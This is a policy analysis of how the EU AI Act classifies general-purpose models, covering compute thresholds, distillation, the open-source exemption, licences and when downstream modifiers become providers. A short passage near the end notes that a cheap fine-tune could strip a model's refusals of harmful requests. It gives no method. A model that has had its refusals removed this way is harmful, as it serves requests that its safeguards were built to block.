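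The cost of reaching 10^25 operations has also changed. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second needs about 7 million hours to do that many. At $2 an hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for V3, that comes to $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford this, and newer chips reduce the cost further.

#### Learning from another model

In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can gain much of the teacher's skill without repeating the teacher's training. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate the outputs (unless they are public) but not the compute used to train the teacher.

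Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating a trillion tokens takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on those tokens adds 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of the threshold. That total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which was five times the threshold.

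In 2025, DeepSeek used distillation to make several small open models from the Llama and Qwen families much better at mathematics and programming. It fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. New York's legislature anticipated the problem in a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. My student model would cost well under that to distill, and so would most small student models.

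#### Extra computation at use

A model can also do better when it uses more computation on each question, for example by reasoning at length or by trying a problem a hundred times and keeping the best answer. This computation doesn't count toward the training total. A host can cap it for customers, but someone who runs downloaded weights on enough chips may get results that the developer never saw in its own tests.

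In the Code's text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that their risk assessments should consider the computing resources available when people use the model, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. This affects how thoroughly a provider tests a top-tier model, but it doesn't apply to models whose training compute kept them out of the tier.

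#### Undisclosed figures

Providers report their compute to the Commission but need not publish it. If a model's weights are open, anyone can count its parameters and see how many are active, which gives half of the formula for estimating compute. The files do not show how many tokens the developer used, or how much synthetic data it generated and discarded. For those figures, a regulator depends on the developer's statements or records, and the records may be in another country.

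The permitted error matters for models near the compute threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP meets the accuracy standard even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which would put the model in the top tier.

### A biology model outside the tier

Some models may be dangerous because of what they specialise in. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model that works with proteins instead of human language. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which lets users design new proteins. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger versions only as a hosted service with safety filters.

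The researchers break a biological attack down into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that a model like ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement, not the result of laboratory tests, and that other experts think today's biological tools add little to the real risk. EvolutionaryScale has said that it filtered the open version's training data to make the model worse at handling sequences of concern, such as those from viruses.

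Their legal argument is stronger. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its guidelines tie that status to generating language, or images or video from text, which ESM3 does not do. The guidelines also list a model of physical systems as an example of one too narrow to qualify. A protein model can therefore fall outside the tier no matter how dangerous it is, even though Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input and output that the Commission may consider, and the Act's recitals mention weapons development among the systemic risks.

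Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to cover a model that does many tasks within biology, and then designate ESM3. It could revise the language test in its guidelines, which it can do without anyone else's consent. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to enter the top tier. Or the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

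Revising the language test would not be enough to cover the version that anyone can download. The paper treats the compute requirement as already met, but its figures for the smallest model (1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens) give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the general-purpose threshold. The Commission would have to rely on its exception for unusually versatile models below that threshold, or set a separate one for biology.

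President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set a precedent for a separate threshold. Its reporting requirements began at 10^26 operations for models in general and at 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even the lower threshold would not have covered the open version of ESM3. Regulators probably have to assess small specialised models by what they can do, because any compute threshold low enough to cover the dangerous ones would also cover thousands of harmless ones.

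### The threshold may soon catch too many models

The threshold misses some capable models, and it also covers a growing number that are no longer exceptional. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned about this when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but in their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

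This matters because the chapter's demands suit companies with large safety teams. A developer that trains an ordinary model in 2027 could face the same process as the company with the best model. Developers of open-weight models would be affected more than most, because many of them trail the leaders and because a model in the top tier loses the exemption for open-source models. Regulators would also have to spread a small staff over many models of little concern.

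The chairs suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, or add criteria based on capability. They said it could also announce that it will enforce the top-tier duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

Raising the threshold is the simplest of these options, but it would make designation more important. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which seems reasonable for a model of its age, but it would also exclude any newer model that gets much better results from the same compute. A fast procedure for contesting the presumption would exempt weak models one by one and keep strong ones covered. It would create more work for the Commission, and small developers would need to know how to use it.

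#### Whether the threshold has changed

Under Article 51(3), as quoted on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so without reopening the AI Act itself, by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

In April 2026 the European Commission still gave 10^25 FLOP as the current threshold. When it announced the start of enforcement that August, it mentioned neither a new figure nor a list of systemic-risk models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish such a list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A list would be particularly useful to people who build on open-weight models, who otherwise have to rely on the publisher to tell them which tier a model is in or try to estimate its training compute themselves.

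Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. If the Commission follows that order, it may change the threshold well before it has a better way to find the models that the threshold misses.

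### Numerical triggers in other jurisdictions

California, New York and South Korea also use compute to decide which developers must meet special safety rules. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its top tier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act add a revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a decree, under which the rules apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

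| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue or user test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text (indicative) | None | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation below it | None for the presumption; user numbers can support a designation | 2 August 2025 |
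| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus the decree's other criteria | None for the safety duties; separate tests decide whether a foreign company needs a local representative | 22 January 2026 |

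Neither of the two historical models would meet the compute test in California, New York or South Korea. Llama 3.1 405B reaches 38% of the 10^26 threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 about 3%. At the chip prices used above, a training run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million, so these laws are aimed at a small group of very well-funded developers. The high threshold avoids the overcrowding that worries the Code's chairs, but it also leaves out more of the models that get good results from little compute. Neither American law lets officials designate a model below the threshold, as the Commission can. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

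#### What a revenue test does to publishers of weights

A revenue test protects small companies from paperwork they can't afford. For hosted models, revenue is also somewhat related to risk, because a company with little revenue usually has few users, and a dangerous model with few users does less harm.

That connection no longer holds once the weights are public. A start-up can train a model with its investors' money, give the weights away and earn almost nothing, while millions of people use the model. If its revenue is below $500 million, it avoids California's heavier duties, even though its model can do as much damage as the same model released by Meta. Other companies may earn far more from hosting the model than its developer does, but their revenue doesn't count unless they are the developer's affiliates. The test therefore tends to favour developers who publish their weights over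 those who charge for access. Lawmakers may want to support open models this way, but the advantage is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

Officials may struggle to get the evidence they need to classify a foreign publisher's model. California counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates, including sales outside the state, so a large Chinese technology group could easily meet the revenue test. A private Chinese start-up is harder to assess because officials would need its training records, its accounts and perhaps those of its owners, and it may have no American office from which to request them.

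South Korea uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. A company with no office in the country needs a representative if its total annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), if its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won, or if it averages at least a million Korean users a day. A small foreign developer that only publishes weights may fall below all three thresholds, however many Koreans run its model, because it has no service revenue and no daily users to count. The EU has no revenue threshold for this duty but exempts some providers of open-source models.

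## The European exemption for free and open-source models

Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act give every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market some basic duties, mostly to write documents and share them. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of free and open-source models from three of these duties if the model is below the top tier. The Digital Omnibus kept this exemption, which is separate from the one for AI systems.

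### Which duties fall away

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep two sets of documents: technical documentation that the authorities can request, and documentation for companies that build the model into their own products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the first set covers the model's architecture, training process and data, computing resources and energy consumption. The second covers the model's purpose, how to connect it to other software and where the training data came from.

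The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Writers, artists and other rights holders can opt out of having their works mined for data, and the policy must ensure that the provider finds and respects these opt-outs. In addition, the provider must publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

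| Duty | Article | With the open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | 53(1)(a) | Removed |
| Information for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Removed |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Remains |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Remains |
| Cooperation with the authorities | 53(3) | Remains |
| Authorised representative (non-EU providers only) | 54 | Removed |

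The exemption ends when a model is classed as systemic-risk. Its provider must then meet every duty in the table and the heavier ones for the top tier, however permissive the licence. The exemption is therefore useful mainly for models that took between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 is in that range and Llama 3.1 405B is above it. A developer that publishes a model just below the upper threshold and later trains it past that threshold must write the missing documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative.

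Lawmakers kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training-data summary because releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, according to Recital 104 of the EU AI Act. For example, a model's downloadable weights do not come with a list of the books and websites used to train it.

### What the licence must allow

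Article 53(2) requires a "free and open-source licence" but does not list the clauses that would disqualify one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the term to cover only licences that let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model.

The provider cannot charge for access. It may check downloaders' identities for safety or security reasons, but it cannot discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence may require users to credit the developer, keep the copyright notice, and release modified versions under the same or comparable terms.

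The guidelines give four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- It allows only research or other non-commercial use.
- It forbids distribution ("you may use the model, but you may not distribute the model").
- It requires an additional licence once a user's product passes a certain number of monthly users.
- It requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

### What counts as monetisation

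A provider can also lose the exemption by making people pay in some other way. The European Commission considers a model monetised if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if users must buy support or training to get access. A model that is available only on the provider's own website does not qualify if users have to pay or look at paid advertisements.

Developers can offer optional services, including paid support and premium versions with extra features, without losing the exemption. DeepSeek can therefore charge for hosted access to a model as long as anyone can also download the weights and use them for free. Payments between microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover) do not disqualify a model.

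The European Commission's reading is more generous than Recital 103 of the AI Act, which treats paid technical support and other services related to a model as monetisation, without distinguishing optional services from compulsory ones. If the EU's Court of Justice took that wording literally, many companies that publish weights and sell hosting would lose the exemption. The Court might well prefer the Commission's reading, since recitals are not binding and Article 53(2) does not mention money.

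The guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. If users must provide personal data to get a model, the Commission treats this as payment unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain. The recital would also allow uses that improve compatibility or interoperability. A developer that asks for an email address before each download and adds it to a sales list could lose its exemption, though a regulator would have trouble detecting this.

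Such forms are still fairly rare. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with some kind of gate accounted for about 3.6% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025. Only a third of those downloads were of models that required users to share information about themselves. The other models just required users to accept conditions.

### What must be public

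The provider must publish the model's parameters (including the weights), its architecture and information on how to use it. The usage information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the tools and infrastructure needed to build it into a product. All this must be clear enough for people to run and change the model.

Training data, training code and test results are not on the list. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, expects developers of open-source AI to provide detailed information about the training data. A model can therefore be open-source under the AI Act without meeting the Initiative's definition.

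The exemption also cannot apply until the developer publishes the weights. In a staged release like Mistral's, the developer of a model below the top tier has the full set of duties during the preview and may be exempt from some of them once the weights can be downloaded.

### Three licences compared

| Licence | Example | Deciding term | Meets the licence condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (MIT) | Users must keep the copyright notice and licence text | Yes |
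| Llama 3.1 Community License | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | No |
| Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 | Cohere's Command R+ | No commercial use | No |

Apache 2.0 is about as permissive as MIT. It adds a patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change, but this does not restrict what they can do with the model. Either licence meets the first condition, but V4.1-Flash would still have to be below the top tier and meet the other conditions.

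Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which puts it below the top tier, so whether it is exempt depends on its licence. The licence disqualifies it because it sets a limit of 700 million users. Almost everyone can still use the model commercially, since the limit applies only to the handful of Meta's rivals that were already that large when the model was released. But the Commission gives a user limit as an example of a disqualifying restriction and makes no exception for high limits. Meta must therefore provide the documentation for Llama 3.1 8B, though it has until August 2027 because the model dates from 2024.

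Other Meta licences have similar problems. The terms for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU, which is hard to reconcile with free access for anyone. The commercial terms of Muse Spark Open probably disqualify its licence as well.

Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, more clearly fails to qualify for the exemption. Researchers can download and modify it, but businesses need a separate agreement. The guidelines rule out both non-commercial restrictions and charging businesses for what academics get free. Cohere must therefore give universities the same documentation as the provider of a closed model would, even if they regard Command R+ as open.

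### Clauses that forbid harmful use

Some developers use the licence to forbid things like weapons development, and it is unclear whether their models still qualify for the exemption. Paragraph 80 of the European Commission's guidelines allows restrictions on use only to ensure attribution or keep later versions under comparable terms. But paragraph 84 also allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria, and must not unfairly target particular users.

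Paragraph 84 is most sensibly read as an exception to paragraph 80, since it would otherwise have no effect, and none of the Commission's four examples of disqualifying terms is a safety clause. A narrow ban on using the model to develop biological weapons should therefore be acceptable, while a ban on anything "unethical" is probably too vague. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 also forbade people to use the models' output to improve competing language models. That restriction protects Meta's business rather than the public, so paragraph 84 would not cover it.

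Restrictions on military use are harder to judge. Meta's usage policy for Llama forbids military use, and a general ban might count as proportionate. In November 2024, however, Meta said that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The restriction is now hard to call non-discriminatory, because it allows one country's military to use the model and excludes most others.

A developer that wants to be certain of the exemption has a reason to choose MIT or Apache 2.0 and leave out any safety clause. This is an odd incentive for a safety law to create, but leaving out the clauses probably does little harm. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licence conditions are very effective, and such conditions will not deter someone planning an attack. They are more useful against companies that host a model, because a developer can find those companies and sue them. The Commission could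 remove most of the uncertainty by publishing a few sample clauses that it accepts.

### The open-washing criticism

Critics accuse some developers of "open-washing", or claiming the benefits of openness while withholding much of what makes it valuable to others. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) treat open-washing as a form of "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They see the exemption as a bargain in which developers get lighter regulation in return for contributing something useful. A company could cheat by putting a model behind sign-up forms and restrictive licences, leaving out documentation, or releasing a model that hardly anyone can afford to run.

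These are hypotheses about what companies might do, not documented abuses of the exemption. The researchers support them partly with examples from other fields, such as Japan's use of a scientific research exemption to continue whaling. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which now rule out most restrictive licences and some sign-up forms.

Developers could still use other tactics to qualify for the exemption while making a model hard for others to use. A trillion-parameter model can qualify even if running it takes a rack of expensive chips. The guidelines also do not require a developer to publish the safety filters it uses on its hosted version, so a company that downloads the weights may have to build its own.

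The legal benefit of open-washing is modest, though. The exemption saves a developer from preparing two sets of documents and paying for a representative, both of which a company the size of Meta can easily do. Yew and colleagues mention other advantages of publishing a model, such as attracting talented staff and getting outsiders to improve it for free. These probably give a large company more reason to appear open than the exemption does.

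### How many open models disclose their training data

The criticism is more convincing when it comes to training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, compared the documentation of 41 language-model releases with 24 criteria for disclosing how a developer carried out the main stage of training. Their sample included 27 releases with public weights but limited access to data and code:

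- 23 met the criterion for stating the amount of training data.
- Five met the criterion for explaining how the developer acquired the data.
- One met the criterion for identifying the main public datasets.
- None met the criteria for breaking the data down by subject area or publishing the training code.

Many low-scoring models have permissive licences. Mistral 7B, licensed under Apache 2.0, met one of the 24 criteria. DeepSeek's score fell from six for its earliest models to three for V4-Flash. The other 14 releases in the sample, which came with substantial access to data and code, met between 14 and 18 criteria. Part of that gap results from the method, because the researchers used access to data and code both to group the models and to score them.

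The researchers generally included only models with a technical report, so the sample is probably better documented than the market as a whole. ChatGPT scored the models first, and both researchers then checked every entry, but the second checker could see the earlier results. The criteria are also strict, so a developer can fail one and still disclose something useful. Even so, the study is unlikely to have missed good disclosure by most of the 27.

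Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025. These figures cover image and speech models as well as language models. The researchers classed a modified model as undisclosed if its documentation named no added data, even when the original was well documented. Repackaged models have become much more popular, so part of the fall may reflect changes in what people download rather than greater secrecy among developers.

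Some developers have a legal reason not to publish their training data. As *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out, anyone can search a published dataset for sensitive material, so developers who publish their data run a higher risk of liability than those who don't. The public summary is a compromise, since it describes the data without releasing it.

Open developers were among the first to publish these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four in January 2026, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Three of the four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative and SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration. The paper found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, got the best grades and Microsoft's document got the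 worst. The paper graded optional fields as if they were compulsory, so the grades do not measure legal compliance.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article about the same research, describes open-source developers as leading in transparency. Five documents are weak evidence for that. By the start of enforcement in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covered many more.

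### What publication already supplies

The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by open models' contribution to research and economic growth, and partly by their transparency. If a model's weights, architecture and usage information are public, much of the required documentation would repeat what anyone can already find.

This is largely true for companies that build on a model. The Dutch recruitment company can already test V4.1-Flash itself. If DeepSeek qualifies for the exemption, the recruitment company can also look up the model's limitations, because publishing them is one of the conditions. It still lacks an account of the training data, but the public summary should cover at least part of that.

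The authorities lose more, because nobody can work out from the weights how much energy the training took or which tests the developer ran, and an exempt provider need not document either. The Commission can still ask, since the duty to cooperate remains, but it may have to wait while the provider reconstructs the answer. The missing documentation matters most for models near 10^25 FLOP, because it would normally include the training compute, which helps determine whether the exemption applies at all.

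The exemption's savings matter to small developers. The Swiss AI Initiative is outside the EU, so without the exemption it would need a representative there to release Apertus for free. A volunteer project in Brazil or India would also need one, and would have less money to pay for it.

Transparency does not justify exempting large companies from appointing an EU representative, however. Public weights can replace some of the documentation, but they don't give the AI Office anyone to contact. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab could find a training summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models. An open licence does not excuse any of them from the summary or the copyright policy, but if their models qualify for the exemption, they need not have anyone in the EU whom the AI Office can ask for either document.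 Lawmakers could fix this by limiting the exemption from Article 54 to small companies, universities and volunteer projects.

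## Who is responsible after a model has been modified

The AI Act's rules for systems cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but its rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ. Someone who changes a downloaded model therefore either becomes a provider or has no duties under the model rules.

### From the developer to the user

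Suppose DeepSeek uploads V4.1-Flash to Hugging Face. A Belgian start-up downloads it, fine-tunes it to write better Dutch and publishes the new version. A Dutch recruitment company uses the Belgian version to build a tool that ranks job applicants, then sells the tool to a hospital, which uses it to hire nurses.

DeepSeek is the provider of the original model. Under section 3 of the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository is still its provider, so Hugging Face does not become the provider by hosting the files. A company that pays a contractor to develop a model and then releases it is also the provider. If a consortium releases a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

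The Belgian start-up becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The recruitment company is the provider of a high-risk system but not of the model inside it. The hospital is a deployer of the tool and has no duties for the model. The Commission's FAQ gives the similar example of an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market. That employer does not have to check whether the model complies with the Act.

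A company can also become a model provider without releasing a model. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that retrained an open model heavily enough and used it to decide on loans could therefore be a provider.

When someone downloads a model's weights and modifies them, it is usually clear who made the change. It is less clear when a customer uses a hosted fine-tuning service, because the customer supplies the data but the developer trains the model on its own computers and keeps the weights. The Commission would assess such cases individually and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

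### Developers that exclude the EU

A model can enter the EU inside another company's product even if its developer never offers it there. For example, an American developer might supply a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the program is. The American developer is then the model's provider, even if it has no European customers of its own.

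The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU. If the Canadian company sells its program in France anyway, it becomes the provider of the model as well as the program, and would have to document how someone else trained the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that shifting responsibility to people without practical control can undermine risk management, and this rule could have that effect.

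It is unclear how well such an exclusion, like the one in Meta's terms for some versions of Llama 3.2, works for published weights. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it. The guidelines do not explain whether a sentence in the licence is enough to exclude the EU when people there can still download the model. If it is, a developer can easily escape the model rules while copies of its model circulate in Europe. The exclusion would also disqualify the licence from the open-source exemption, so a company that became the provider would have to write the full documentation.

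### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Recital 97 notes only that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". The Commission considers a downstream modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines use training compute as an indication of such a change. A modifier probably counts as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

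If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, it should use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The costs in the table are based, as before, on a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

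| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | One-third line (FLOP) | Cost of reaching the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical large model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | $14 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $18 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $1.5 million |
| Systemic-risk model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| Other general-purpose model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |

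The fallback values can be much stricter than the normal rule. If DeepSeek had not published enough information to estimate V3's training compute, a company modifying the model could have become a provider after spending $46,000 on chips instead of $1.5 million. A developer that keeps its training figures secret therefore adds to the regulatory burden on people who build on its model. The fallback for systemic-risk models would rise if the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold.

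#### What a new provider must do

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. The original provider keeps its duties for the original model, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both companies may therefore need to comply. A modifier that releases its version under a free and open-source licence could presumably use the open-source exemption for its share of the documentation.

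The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission presumes the modified version also belongs in the top tier, so the modifier must notify the Commission and then assess and reduce the systemic risks. The guidelines limit the paperwork to the modification but do not mention a similar limit for the safety duties.

#### A modification well above the line

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, has modified an open model on this scale. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed in March 2026, after users spotted references to Kimi, that it had built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total training compute. Cursor's own training therefore took about three times as much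 compute as the original, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

Cursor released Composer 2.5, based on the same Kimi model, in May. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%, almost six times the amount used for the original model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of code, then trained it in a simulated version of Cursor's software, rewarding correct, concise results.

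Under the guidelines, Cursor is probably the provider of both Composer models in the EU, unless it can show that a coding model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. As the provider, Cursor would have to publish a summary describing its additional training data, which the article lists as undisclosed.

#### Adding up the compute

When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission adds the compute used to train them to the new model's total, which also affects the new model's tier. If Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, Composer 2 would therefore be above the 10^25 threshold.

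Under this way of counting, it seems that a model can reach the top tier without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and another company trains it with a further 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the top tier. If the original developer had done the extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. But the other company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is probably not a provider and does not have to notify.

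### Why the Commission chose compute

Many European companies adapt existing models rather than develop their own. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack said that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened" with all the duties of a provider. With a compute test, most of these companies can quickly see that they are exempt. California's vetoed SB 1047 also used a compute threshold for fine-tuned models.

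The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. If a company trains all of a model's parameters on a given number of tokens, the compute is proportional to the number of parameters. A third of the original compute therefore corresponds to roughly a third of the original data. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 5 trillion tokens. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model noticeably and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions.

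The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original compute, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could in principle treat a smaller but significant modification as creating a new provider. However, in its FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission tells companies that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A start-up that relied on this answer would have good reason to complain if the Commission later applied a stricter test.

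In a doubtful case, the AI Office would probably start by talking to the company. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has mainly relied on technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. Discussions could work with a company like Cursor, but not with an anonymous account on Hugging Face.

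### Small changes with large effects

Fine-tuning the hypothetical model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train with a further 10^21 FLOP would cost about $1,400. This would use one ten-thousandth of the compute at which the modifier would probably become a provider, yet it could be enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Compute measures how much training someone did, but not what the training was for. A company could spend $20 million teaching the same model Finnish grammar and become the provider of a systemic-risk model without making it any more dangerous.

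Small modifications can also change what a model can do, as happened when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Llama 3.1 8B. Even if the 800,000 training examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, training on them once would take only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold, one third of the compute used to train the original Llama model, is roughly 600 times higher.

Some changes use no training compute. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, count "scaffolding" as a modification. Scaffolding is software built around a model, for example to let it use tools or work through a task in steps. They point out that anyone who modifies a model can increase risk by improving its capabilities or weakening its safeguards, and may do so by accident.

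A compute threshold may also influence how companies modify models. Yew and colleagues suggest that companies using high-risk systems might adjust a model through prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so they can deny having made a "substantial modification". The effect on the model's behaviour could be the same. A company close to the one-third threshold would have a similar reason to choose the method that uses less training compute.

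The guidelines also do not specify whether smaller modifications are counted together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total in case they are. This does not help much when several people modify an open model in turn. If five developers each add 10% of the original training compute, together they have added 50%, but none of them has individually reached the one-third threshold.

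### Responsibility below the line

A modifier below the one-third threshold has no obligations under the rules for models, so it does not have to document the change, test the result or tell the original developer. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether some modified models are unregulated, partly because the Act does not clearly define "model".

The law firm Orrick argues that if the modifier is not a provider, responsibility for the modified model implicitly stays with the original provider. It suggests an exception, based on the EU's general guide to product rules, for modifiers who release the model under their own name or trademark. If regulators applied this exception broadly, it would largely replace the one-third rule, because people who publish fine-tuned models usually give them new names. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the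 Commission's view that only a significant change makes the modifier a provider.

A company that licenses its model to a few known customers could manage responsibility for their modifications. Orrick recommends contracts that require customers to report changes, allow audits and repay any fines they cause. The publisher of an open model cannot impose such terms without risking the model's open-source status, and it does not know who its users are. It would be unreasonable to expect DeepSeek to keep records of every version of V4.1-Flash that strangers make.

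The original developer's responsibility is clearer for systemic-risk models, whose providers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The Commission makes anyone who makes large changes to such a model responsible for systemic risk because it believes the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of those changes. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller changes and should include them in its assessment. Removing a model's refusals is one of the easiest changes to foresee. The rules for models below the top tier require no risk assessment, so the publisher of a smaller open model has no duty under them to consider what others might do to it.

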